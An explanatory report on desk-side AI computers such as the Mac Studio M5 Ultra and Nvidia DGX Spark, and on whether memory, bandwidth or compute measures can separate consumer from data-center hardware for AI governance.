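# Desk-side AI machines and the line between consumer and data-center hardware

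## Why AI hardware rules look for a line, and the machines near it

Hardware-based AI governance is the attempt to control who can build and run powerful AI systems by controlling the chips those systems need. The United States requires export licenses for the strongest AI chips, and some proposed treaties would go further and limit how much computing power anyone may gather in one place without supervision. These rules usually target data centers, buildings where companies run thousands of AI chips together. They mostly don't cover laptops, gaming PCs and workstations, and the people who write the rules generally intend this.

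For a long time this took little thought, because no computer that a private person would buy could do much with a large AI model. Now some can. Apple (2026) says the M5 Ultra, the chip in its top desktop computer, the Mac Studio, can run models with hundreds of billions of parameters entirely on the machine. The Mac Studio is about 20 centimeters square and weighs 3.6 kilograms. It is a desk-side machine, meaning a desktop or laptop that one person can buy and run, with enough memory for large AI models. A rule that exempts such machines but covers data centers has to rest on a measurable difference between them.

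### Parameters, training and running

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that set how strongly one value inside the model affects another. To produce text, the computer turns the words so far into numbers, multiplies them through the parameters layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Muse Spark Open, a Meta model that anyone can download, has 816 billion parameters.

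Training is the search for good parameter values. The developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes all those changes, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running a finished model doesn't change its parameters. As a rule of thumb, each token takes six arithmetic operations per parameter in training and two in running. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation per token, but its total is far larger mainly because it processes so many more tokens. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for AI models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recounts that history. One H100, the Nvidia data-center chip the field uses as a yardstick, would need more than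 3,000 years at full speed to perform that many operations, so a developer who wants to finish training in a few months needs tens of thousands of chips working together. Running the finished model takes only one machine that can hold it, though it may run slowly.

Four properties of the hardware decide how well either job goes. Memory capacity comes first, since a model that does not fit does not run at any useful speed. At the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, Muse Spark Open would fill about 1,630 gigabytes. Quantization, which means storing the numbers with fewer bits, shrinks it: in 4-bit form the model takes about 493GB, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. (Half a byte each would give 408GB. Formats of this kind also store scaling factors, and developers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision.)

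Memory bandwidth is how many gigabytes per second a chip can read from its own memory. It limits how fast a model can produce text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every new token. Two machines in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* show that bandwidth is separate from capacity. The DGX Spark, a small AI computer from Nvidia, has 128GB of memory and reads it at 273GB per second. The RTX 5070, a gaming card with the same number of graphics cores, has only 12GB but reads it at 672GB per second. The gaming card cannot hold a 100GB model. The Spark can, but if the model uses all its parameters for each token, the Spark can produce at most 2.7 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read.

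The third property, arithmetic speed, matters most when a chip processes many tokens at once, as in training or reading a long prompt. The chip then fetches the parameters once for all those tokens, so multiplication becomes the slowest step.

Interconnect bandwidth is how much data per second a chip can exchange with other chips or machines. It starts to matter when a job is too big for one chip and several have to exchange intermediate results. Makers quote link speeds in gigabits (Gb) and memory speeds in gigabytes (GB). A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the links look faster relative to memory than they are. The Mac Studio's Thunderbolt 5 ports carry up to 120Gb (15GB) per second, about an eightieth of the rate at which the M5 Ultra reads its own memory.

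### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

For arithmetic speed there is an official unit. Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure that US export rules use, among other tests, to decide which chips need a license:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The formula doubles this number because each multiply-accumulate consists of two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so its TPP is still 15,840. If the formula left out bit length, the chip's score would double just because it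 was using less precise numbers. When a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

The formula also excludes the speedup from sparsity, in which a chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern. Advertised speeds tend to include it. Nvidia rates the DGX Spark at one petaflop, or a thousand trillion operations per second, on 4-bit numbers, but Tom's Hardware notes that the speed without sparsity is about 500 trillion. That figure already counts each multiply-add as two operations, so multiplying it by the bit length gives the Spark a TPP of roughly 500 × 4 = 2,000.

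An H100-equivalent is computing power equal to one H100, a TPP of 15,840. Dividing the total TPP of any collection of chips by that number gives its size in H100-equivalents, and at least one treaty proposal sets its limit at 16. A DGX Spark is about an eighth of an H100-equivalent, but it has 128GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80GB. TPP doesn't account for memory, so a machine with a lower TPP can hold a larger model.

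### Why exempt consumer machines at all

One advantage of a training threshold, according to Pistillo and colleagues, is that it spares "small companies, academic institutions, and individual researchers", since training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually takes specialized hardware. Their threshold applies to the operations a developer actually uses to train a model, whereas a hardware rule applies to what a machine could do, even if its owner never trains anything. A hardware rule therefore covers many people who would never come near the training threshold. Exempting consumer machines excludes some of these people.

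The most obvious reason for rules to separate consumer from data-center hardware is the number of owners. PC makers ship more than two hundred million computers a year to households, schools and small firms. Far fewer companies own data centers full of AI chips, and those companies have compliance departments and long contracts with electricity suppliers.

Privacy would be a separate concern even if the numbers were small. An inspector who wants to know what a data center is computing can ask a business, but checking a Mac means looking inside someone's personal computer, where they keep letters, photographs and medical records. Reporting features built into the chip would avoid home inspections, but they would still reveal to an authority what a private person does at home.

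Rules are also harder to enforce on small machines than on large clusters. Ten thousand H100s draw seven megawatts for the chips alone, enough for a utility to notice, and they need a building with enough cooling for that load. A Mac Studio draws at most 480 watts, according to Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications, which is less than many hair dryers. It can be sent by parcel post, and it looks the same whether it is editing a film or running a language model.

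The last reason for a line is to avoid burdening ordinary trade. In its launch statement for the new Mac Studio, Apple (2026) addresses film editors, visual-effects artists and musicians as well as AI developers, and quotes a speed test for DNA sequencing. In the Malaysian edition, it invites customers to order through the Apple Store app. A license requirement on that machine would affect all of these buyers, and an exporter would have to check purchases that people make on their phones.

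These four reasons concern the burden of covering desk-side machines, and none of them shows that the machines are harmless. The more these machines can do of what a rule is meant to prevent, the more exempting them weakens the rule, even though all four reasons still hold.

The exemption works only if some property separates consumer machines from data-center machines, with room between them. That gap also has to last, which is harder because the products keep changing. Apple says the M5 Ultra's peak AI arithmetic is up to 4.3 times that of the M3 Ultra, the chip it replaced after eighteen months, and memory bandwidth rose by half. Even a ceiling set at twice the M3 Ultra's arithmetic would have exempted one Mac Studio and caught the next. A regulator can raise the ceiling to keep up with consumer machines, but it will eventually exceed the performance of data-center chips already in use.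 Machines can also change after they are sold, because owners can cable several together and workshops can solder extra memory onto a card.

### The machines on sale in late 2026

The machines below are all near any line one might draw, and the last row gives a current data-center chip for comparison. The table includes three kinds of memory. LPDDR is low-power memory developed for phones and laptops, GDDR is the memory used in graphics cards, and HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is stacked chips placed right beside the processor in data-center products. The Macs, AMD's Strix Halo and the DGX Spark have unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor both use directly. The RTX Pro 6000 is Nvidia's workstation graphics card, and the 48GB RTX 4090 is a gaming card that workshops have rebuilt with twice its original memory.

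The Mac Studio figures come from Apple's specifications and, for the cheapest version, from Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*. The laptop's price comes from *How Much Would It Cost To Max Out The New OLED MacBook* (Adorno, 2026). The DGX Spark's memory options and links come from NVIDIA, and the DGX Station's total memory and price come from TechRadar. The remaining figures are makers' specifications and launch prices, and memory has become much more expensive since those launches. Link speeds are in gigabytes per second in one direction.

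| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Fastest external link | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 36 to 128GB LPDDR5X | 460 or 614GB/s | Thunderbolt 5, up to 15GB/s | up to 480W | from $2,499 (36GB) |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96, 256 or 512GB LPDDR5X | 1,200GB/s | Thunderbolt 5, up to 15GB/s | up to 480W | $10,799 (256GB), $22,299 (512GB) |
| MacBook Pro 16-inch, M5 Max | 128GB LPDDR5X | 614GB/s | Thunderbolt 5, up to 15GB/s | 140W charger on earlier 16-inch models | $7,549 (2TB storage) |
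| AMD Strix Halo (Framework Desktop) | up to 128GB LPDDR5X | 256GB/s | USB4, 5GB/s | 120W for the chip | $1,999 at launch (128GB) |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 64 or 128GB LPDDR5X | 273GB/s | network port, up to 25GB/s | 240W supply | $3,999 at launch (128GB) |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 (card only) | 96GB GDDR7 | 1,792GB/s | PCIe 5.0 slot, 64GB/s | 600W | about $8,500 at launch |
| RTX 4090, rebuilt (card only) | 48GB GDDR6X | 1,008GB/s | PCIe 4.0 slot, 32GB/s | 450W | no official price |
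| Nvidia DGX Station | 748GB: 252GB HBM3e, 496GB LPDDR5X | 7,100GB/s (HBM), 396GB/s (LPDDR) | network port, up to 100GB/s | 1,600W | almost $91,100 |
| Nvidia B300 (data-center chip) | 288GB HBM3e | 8,000GB/s | NVLink, 900GB/s | up to 1,400W | no list price |

The 512GB Mac Studio is the newest of these machines. Apple had promised it for late October and opened orders on October 28 at $22,299, with delivery between late November and early December (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). In March 2025 Apple sold the previous model with the same amount of memory for $9,499. It withdrew that option a year later, when memory ran short, and in June 2026 it raised prices across its Macs and iPads, blaming a shortage caused by the AI boom (Ortutay, 2026, *Apple blames inflationary effect of AI for price hikes*). The price of a 512GB machine therefore more than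 doubled in about a year and a half for reasons that have little to do with what the machine can do, so price is probably a poor way to define consumer hardware. At current prices, two 256GB machines cost $701 less than one with 512GB, which gives buyers a small incentive to join machines together.

Memory size would be awkward for a rule-maker to use as the line, since the largest Mac Studio in the table has more memory than the B300. The B300 leads as expected on memory bandwidth, by a factor of nearly seven, and on external link speed, by a factor of sixty. The DGX Station is hard to classify. It is a desktop computer that runs from a wall socket, and one person can buy it for $91,100, but it uses the same generation of chip as the B300, with the same kind of memory and nearly the same bandwidth.

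## How shared memory lets one computer hold a very large model

A gaming PC has two separate pools of memory. The main processor uses system memory, on modules that plug into the motherboard, while the graphics card has its own, faster memory next to the graphics chip. Language models run far better on the graphics chip, so ideally the whole model fits in the card's memory, but most cards don't have enough. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32GB, and even the RTX Pro 6000 workstation card has only 96GB.

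Any part of a model that doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory has to stay in system memory and cross the PCIe slot, the card's connection to the rest of the PC, each time the card needs it. With a 120GB model that uses all its parameters for every token, an RTX Pro 6000 could read 96GB from its own memory in about 54 milliseconds. The other 24GB would take 375 milliseconds to come through the slot at 64GB per second, so the fifth of the model that doesn't fit takes about seven times as long to read as the rest. Software can avoid the slot by having the main processor do the arithmetic for that part, but this doesn't help much because the system memory of a typical desktop PC delivers only about 90GB per second.

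In a unified-memory machine, the graphics processor can read the whole model without going through an expansion slot, and the machine doesn't have to copy the model from one memory to another before running it. *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review*, from LMSYS, the group behind a popular program for running models, reports loading models of 70 and 120 billion parameters this way. Cheap laptops have shared one memory between their main and graphics processors for decades, but their graphics processors were too weak, and their memory too small and slow, for this to be useful for AI.

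### Apple's, AMD's and Nvidia's designs

All three companies build these chips from several dies, separate pieces of silicon in one package. A processor on one die may have to fetch data through another, so the memory works as a single pool only if the connection between the dies can carry data as fast as the memory supplies it.

Apple's M5 Max consists of two dies (Apple, 2026). The M5 Ultra joins two M5 Max chips, which makes four dies. Apple puts the bandwidth between them at over 4.4TB per second, more than three and a half times the chip's memory bandwidth. The connection therefore shouldn't slow memory reads, and software can treat the four dies as a single processor. The M5 Ultra has twice the memory bandwidth of the M5 Max but supports four times as much memory (512GB, up from 128GB), so Apple must be using denser memory chips.

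AMD's Strix Halo puts the memory controller, the circuit that reads and writes the memory, on the same die as the graphics processor, and the main processor reaches memory through that die. Reviewers often describe its memory as divided. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review The GB10 Machine is so Freaking Cool* contrasts the Spark's single pool with a Strix Halo machine whose memory has to be split into 32GB for the processor and 96GB for graphics. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* describes setting such a split by hand on an HP laptop, and warns that a job too big for the graphics share has to swap data in and out.

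The division is a setting, though, and the hardware doesn't require it. AMD's tuning guide for Strix Halo (2026) describes the memory as "mapped, not physically partitioned". The owner can reserve a block for graphics when the machine starts, but AMD recommends keeping that block small, around half a gigabyte, and letting the graphics processor borrow ordinary memory as needed. On Linux, the default limit on this borrowing is about half the total memory. In AMD's example, a machine with 125.65GB of usable memory starts with a limit of 62.82GB, and one command and a restart raise it to 100GB. A rule that counted "graphics memory" would therefore depend on a number the owner can easily change.

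Nvidia's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, combines a processor die that Nvidia developed with the Taiwanese firm MediaTek and a graphics die of Nvidia's own. The memory controller is on the processor die, the reverse of AMD's arrangement (HWCooling, *GB10 or N1X?*). The graphics die has only 24MB of cache, a small, fast store on the chip itself. It has to fetch everything else through the processor die, according to heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor*. The link between the two dies has a combined bandwidth of about 600GB per second, according to Nvidia's slides for the Hot Chips conference (NVIDIA, 2025). That is roughly five times what a PCIe 5 slot offers, according to an Nvidia comparison in TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025). If half of that bandwidth is available in each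 direction, the graphics die can read about 300GB per second, slightly more than the 273GB per second that the memory delivers.

The link is also coherent. Each processor keeps copies of recently used data in its own cache, and when one processor changes a value, the hardware keeps the other from using an old copy. Without coherence, software has to clear those caches at the right moments, which takes time and is easy to get wrong.

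### How much memory a model needs

The calculation has three parts:

memory in GB = (billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + key-value cache + system

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. The system's share covers the operating system, other programs, and some memory that software can't access. On ServeTheHome's DGX Spark, for example, software could access about 120 of the 128GB.

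The key-value cache is the model's working memory for the text so far. When a model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use to find and draw on earlier ones. Recomputing them for every new token would be very wasteful, so the computer stores them, and the store grows with the length of the text:

cache in bytes = tokens × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number

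Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, has 80 layers that each store 2,048 numbers per token in a cache. At two bytes per number, that comes to 328 kilobytes per token, or 43GB for its maximum of 131,072 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, is larger and has the same maximum, but needs only about 5GB. It stores 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, and half of its 36 layers use only the last 128 tokens, so their part of the cache soon stops growing. Model designers have worked to shrink this cache because it takes up expensive memory in data centers, and owners of desk-side machines benefit too.

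The table applies the first part of the formula to four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dates from the end of 2024. Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 are current. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 at the end of October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

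| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Actual "4-bit" file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234GB | 117GB | 59GB | about 65GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342GB | 671GB | 336GB | about 400GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632GB | 816GB | 408GB | 493GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 2,100GB | 1,050GB | 525GB | 605GB |

gpt-oss-120b fits easily on a 128GB machine. The model file and a full cache take about 70GB, which leaves about 50GB of the Spark's visible memory free. A model with the same number of parameters stored at 8 bits each would leave only 3GB for the cache, which is too little for a full-length one. NVIDIA advertises that the Spark runs gpt-oss-120b "at full precision", which is true but a little misleading, because OpenAI released the model mostly in a 4-bit format.

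A 512GB Mac Studio can hold DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits with more than 100GB to spare, but not at 8 bits. Muse Spark Open fits but leaves only 19GB for the operating system and the cache together, so the owner can't do much else with the machine, and long documents may be a problem. Mistral Large 4 doesn't fit at 4 bits even in theory. The actual file is 605GB, and Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from a company that makes compressed versions of open-weight models, recommends 630GB of memory for it. To run the model on one Mac, the owner has to go down to about 3 bits.

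The makers' own claims agree with the formula. In May, AMD (2026) announced a successor to Strix Halo with 192GB of memory, due in the third quarter, and said that it could run 300-billion-parameter models at 4 bits. Such a model would take 150GB. Tom's Hardware notes that the graphics processor can use up to 160GB, with the other 32GB reserved for the system. The model would therefore fit, with up to 10GB left for the cache.

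### What quantization costs in quality

Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a few permitted values. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the software takes a block of neighboring parameters, such as 32, and finds the largest in magnitude. If it is 0.7, the software picks a step of 0.1, divides every parameter by it and rounds to a whole number between −7 and 7, which fits in 4 bits. A parameter of 0.31 becomes 3, and the computer later reads it back as 0.30. The file stores the 32 whole numbers along with the step, which is called the block's scaling factor. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, so it takes up about 4.5 bits per parameter. Nvidia therefore reports that it uses about 40% less memory than an 8-bit format, rather than 50% less.

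Each rounding error is small, but there are hundreds of billions of them, and together they change the model's output somewhat. To measure this, Unsloth ran compressed versions of Mistral Large 4 on seven categories of text, including code, tool use and long records of AI agents at work, and compared their predictions with the original model's. Top-1 agreement is how often both models rank the same next token as most likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next token. If the original gives token *t* probability *p*(*t*) and the compressed model gives it *q*(*t*), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of *p*(*t*) × ln(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)), which is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. In the table, bits per parameter are the file size divided by the number of parameters.

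| Version | File size | Bits per parameter | Top-1 agreement | Divergence | Smallest desk-side machine that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1-bit" | 233GB | 1.8 | 90.6% | 0.126 | Mac Studio, 256GB |
| "2-bit" | 378GB | 2.9 | 95.6% | 0.030 | Mac Studio, 512GB |
| "3-bit", small | 424GB | 3.2 | 96.2% | 0.022 | Mac Studio, 512GB |
| "3-bit", large | 493GB | 3.8 | 96.6% | 0.016 | Mac Studio, 512GB (barely) |
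| "4-bit" | 605GB | 4.6 | 97.8% | 0.007 | DGX Station |
| "5-bit" | 784GB | 6.0 | 98.5% | 0.004 | none |
| "6-bit" | 890GB | 6.8 | 98.6% | 0.003 | none |

Unsloth gives no figure for its 8-bit version, but going from "5-bit" to "6-bit" gains only a tenth of a percentage point, so the 8-bit version probably loses little. Below 4 bits, quality falls quickly, and the smallest version has nearly 18 times the divergence of the 4-bit one.

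It is hard to tell what these numbers mean for someone using the model. Unsloth says its smallest version retains 91% of "top-1 accuracy", but the test measured how often that version agreed with the original model, not whether its answers were right. Many disagreements are harmless, as when one model produces "big" and the other "large". But if each token had an independent 96.6% chance of matching, a run of 100 tokens would match completely only about 3% of the time, so nearly every long answer would differ from the original's somewhere. Tests with right and wrong answers, such as math problems or programming tasks, could show whether the answers get worse, but Unsloth reports no such scores for these files. NVIDIA also gives none for its claim that NVFP4 maintains "high accuracy". Both companies have an interest in reporting good results.

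The owner of a 512GB Mac Studio has to choose between Muse Spark Open at 4 bits and the larger 3-bit version of Mistral Large 4, which each take 493GB. Agreement scores compare each model only with its own original, so they don't measure which of the two gives better answers.

### Why mixture-of-experts models fit these machines

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, which suits desk-side machines badly because their memory is large but slow. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of their layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them to run.

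Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*. (Unsloth counts 52 billion because it includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.) Running the 493GB version requires reading about 23GB per token, but all 493GB must be in memory because the next token may need different experts. This design suits unified-memory machines, which have a lot of memory capacity, because it greatly reduces the bandwidth a model needs but not the capacity.

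ServeTheHome's tests show the effect on a DGX Spark. Qwen3 32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters, produced 9 to 10 tokens a second. The gpt-oss-120b model has more than three times as many parameters but produced 14.5 tokens a second, because it uses only about 5 billion parameters per token. The tests used early, untuned software, and the gap should be much wider.

Skipping unused experts helps a single user most. A data-center chip usually serves many people at once, and their tokens use different experts, so with enough users the chip reads most of the model at every step anyway. Data centers still use these models because all the users share those reads. A person alone at a desk has no one to share them with, and a model that would otherwise be very slow becomes usable because it skips experts.

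### Memory capacity as a legal line

A legal limit based on memory capacity would not cleanly separate data-center chips from consumer machines, because the largest Mac Studio has more memory than the B300, and older data-center chips have even less. Any limit low enough to cover the H100, with 80GB, would also cover a 128GB MacBook Pro, a DGX Spark and the larger Strix Halo machines. A 300GB limit would exempt those machines, but it would also exempt the B300, with 288GB, and still cover the largest Mac Studio.

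A limit on memory capacity would also treat computers with the same processor differently. Apple sells the top version of the M5 Ultra with 96GB or 512GB of memory, and the larger memory adds $15,500 to the price, as Miller reports. Both do arithmetic equally fast, but only the 512GB one would need a license.

The rule also has to specify which memory counts. If all of it counts, the rule covers machines that have nothing to do with AI, such as Apple's 2019 Mac Pro, a workstation for film and music studios that came with up to 1.5TB of ordinary system memory. If only the memory that the graphics processor can use counts, the total for a Strix Halo machine depends on its settings. Counting only fast memory would avoid both problems, but the rule would then separate machines mainly by memory speed.

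Memory per machine doesn't clearly separate data-center hardware from desk-side hardware either. Nvidia's current rack-sized system links 72 chips with 288GB each, for a total of almost 21TB, or about 40 times as much as the largest Mac Studio. But a standard server with eight H100s has 640GB, only a quarter more than the Mac Studio and less than the 748GB in a DGX Station. Companies still use many such servers to train models. Owners of smaller machines can also join several together to hold a larger model.

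Even a limit that correctly separated today's consumer and data-center machines wouldn't cap the size of model that an exempt machine can hold. At 16 bits per parameter, a 256GB machine holds at most 128 billion parameters. Unsloth's smallest version of Mistral Large 4 fits more than eight times as many parameters in the same machine, with some loss of quality, and the owner only has to download a file.

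## How fast a large model runs on a desk-side machine

A model that fits in memory may still run too slowly to be useful. The machine first reads the prompt (prefill), then produces the answer token by token (decode). Arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode, so a machine can be fast at one stage and slow at the other.

### Prefill and decode

In prefill, the machine already has every token of the prompt, so it can process thousands of them each time it reads the parameters, and it spends most of its time multiplying. In *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, Willison calls this stage "compute-bound" and notes that it affects how long the user waits for the first word.

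Decode can't work this way, because each token depends on the one before it. For each token, the machine reads every active parameter and performs only about two operations with it.

The DGX Spark illustrates the imbalance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. It can read 273 billion 8-bit parameters from memory per second. It performs about 500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so it should manage about 250 trillion on 8-bit ones, or more than 900 for every parameter it reads. Each token needs only two operations per parameter, so the Spark would have to process around 460 tokens at once before arithmetic became the slower step. A long prompt easily supplies that many, but decoding for a single user processes one token at a time.

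### The bandwidth ceiling

For one user, this gives a simple upper limit on decode speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters read per token

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At 4 bits, those parameters take up 18.5GB. The M5 Ultra reads 1,200GB per second, so it can produce at most 65 tokens a second. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so the chip has to read all 405 billion parameters, or 202.5GB, for each token, which limits it to about 6 tokens a second. DeepSeek-V3 can therefore run about eleven times as fast on the same machine, even though it is the larger model.

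Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so 6 tokens a second can mean a long wait, even though most people read at only around five. If the reasoning runs to 5,000 tokens, the user waits 14 minutes at 6 tokens a second and 77 seconds at 65.

The formula leaves out the key-value cache, which the chip also has to read for each token. The cache hardly affects speed in a short conversation, but in a long one it can matter as much as the parameters. Llama 3.1 70B takes 35GB at 4 bits, and its cache at full context length takes another 43GB, which lowers the ceiling on an M5 Ultra from 34 tokens a second to 15.

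Speculative decoding partly gets around the limit. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would read a short prompt. If three guesses are right, one read of the parameters produces at least three tokens. LMSYS measured speedups of up to two times on the Spark with this method. Some newer models have the draft component built in, which developers call multi-token prediction. The gain is greater for predictable text and smaller in mixture-of-experts models, where the guessed tokens may need different experts.

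Prefill also has a maximum speed, equal to the machine's arithmetic speed divided by twice the number of active parameters. For Llama 3.1 70B at 8 bits on a Spark, that is 250 trillion ÷ 140 billion, or about 1,800 tokens a second.

### How close real machines come

The table compares measured speeds with the decode ceiling, which counts parameters only. The Llama and gpt-oss tests are from an LMSYS review that doesn't state its prompt lengths. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) compared the M5 Max, a laptop-class chip, with the RTX Pro 6000 on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an Alibaba model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. It also tested Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 3 billion active parameters, on the M5 Max. The last row is an older Hardware Corner test of DeepSeek-V3 on the M3 Ultra.

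| Machine | Model and bits | Context (tokens) | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) | Decode ceiling | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | Llama 3.1 70B, 8-bit | – | 803 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 69% |
| DGX Spark | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | – | 7,991 | 20.5 | 34 | 60% |
| DGX Spark | gpt-oss-20b, mostly 4-bit | – | 2,053 | 49.7 | 74 | 67% |
| RTX Pro 6000 | gpt-oss-20b, mostly 4-bit | – | 10,108 | 215 | 484 | 44% |
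| M5 Max | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 4-bit | 32K | 1,068 | 54.9 | 123 | 45% |
| RTX Pro 6000 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 4-bit | 32K | 2,582 | 91.3 | 358 | 25% |
| M5 Max | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 8-bit | 4K | 754 | 79.3 | 205 | 39% |
| M5 Max | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 8-bit | 64K | 1,432 | 48.2 | 205 | 24% |
| M3 Ultra | DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | 8K | 9.0 | 6.2 | 44 | 14% |

(OpenAI kept some frequently used layers of gpt-oss-20b at 16 bits, so its 3.6 billion active parameters take about 3.7GB rather than 1.8GB.)

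No machine exceeds its ceiling, and the dense models on the Spark reach 60 to 70% of theirs. Strix Halo seems to do about as well. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* tested an AMD machine of this type with Llama 3.1 70B at 3 bits and found that none of the three machines it compared, the AMD, the Spark and a Mac Studio, handled the model well, at six to seven tokens a second. Strix Halo's ceiling would be just under 10 tokens a second at exactly 3 bits per weight. Files labeled "3-bit" usually average somewhat more than that, so the true ceiling is probably lower and the machine's speed closer to it.

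On current hardware, measured speed falls furthest below what memory bandwidth would allow when a model with few active parameters runs on a chip with fast memory. The RTX Pro 6000 can read 5GB of active parameters in 2.8 milliseconds, but each token in the Qwen test took 11. The other 8 went on work that faster memory only partly helps with, such as reading the cache, choosing experts and starting hundreds of small programs on the graphics processor. The M5 Max spent 8 milliseconds reading the parameters and about 10 on everything else. As a result, the card was only 1.7 times as fast as the laptop chip, despite having almost three times the bandwidth.

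Context length also explains part of the gap. On the M5 Max, Qwen3-Coder-Next's generation speed fell from 79 to 48 tokens a second as the text grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Prefill speed first rose, reaching 1,887 tokens a second at 32,000 tokens, because longer prompts keep the arithmetic units busier. It then fell because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones, which takes more work as the text grows.

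The DeepSeek-V3 result is so poor that software is the likely cause. The Mac took almost 15 minutes to process a prompt of 8,001 tokens. Prefill is normally tens or hundreds of times faster than decode, but in this test the two ran at nearly the same speed, which suggests that the program wasn't processing the prompt in large batches. A regulator who took this test as typical would badly underestimate the machine.

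Even between well-supported machines, bandwidth predicts speed only roughly. The M4 Max, Apple's previous chip of this class, has twice the Spark's bandwidth, but in tests by Tom's Hardware it decoded 27% to 82% faster than the Spark's GB10 chip, depending on the model. With gpt-oss-120b, the M4 Max was 1.5 times as fast as the GB10 and 1.6 times as fast as Strix Halo. Tom's Hardware also reports that the Spark finished one long-context job first, and used less energy, because its much faster prefill more than made up for its slower decode.

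This matters for AI agents, which read far more than they write. An agent that fixes a bug may read dozens of files and change ten lines. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* uses a test that replays recorded agent sessions, and reports that most of the test's work is prompt processing. For such jobs, limited memory bandwidth would slow text generation, which is the smaller part of the work.

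### The M5 Ultra since its release

Apple put the M5 Ultra on sale on September 22, 2026. In Apple's own tests, it processes prompts (prefill) up to 4 times as fast as the M3 Ultra, and the M5 Max does so up to 3.9 times as fast as the M4 Max. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* applied the factor of four to token generation (decode) and predicted that a DeepSeek model running at 35 tokens a second on an M3 Ultra would exceed 120 on the M5 Ultra. But memory bandwidth rose by only half, so about 53 tokens a second is a better guess with the same software and settings.

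*Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra* (Lawton, 2026) compares the speed of two Alibaba models on both machines, each with 256GB of memory. A dense model with 27 billion parameters ran 42% faster on the M5 Ultra, slightly less than the increase in memory bandwidth. A mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters ran 66% faster, reaching 114 tokens a second. As Lawton points out, faster memory alone can't explain the 66% gain, so the new chip's faster arithmetic probably helped.

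RigBase, a site that collects speed measurements of home AI machines, lists several M5 Ultra tests from late November and early December. Its *Apple M5 Ultra 80-core 256GB (oMLX oQ4h + MTP)* (2026) gives the figures for Hy4 Flash, a Tencent model. Its *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026) gives those for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and its *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) gives the Qwen result.

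| Model and bits | Prompt (tokens) | Prefill (tokens/s) | Wait for first token | Decode (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Flash, 4-bit | 16K | 2,717 | 6 seconds | 69.8 |
| Hy4 Flash, 4-bit | 128K | 2,623 | 50 seconds | 52.5 |
| Hy4 Flash, 4-bit | 200,000 | 2,562 | 78 seconds | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about 2-bit | 1K | 466 | 2 seconds | 28.3 |
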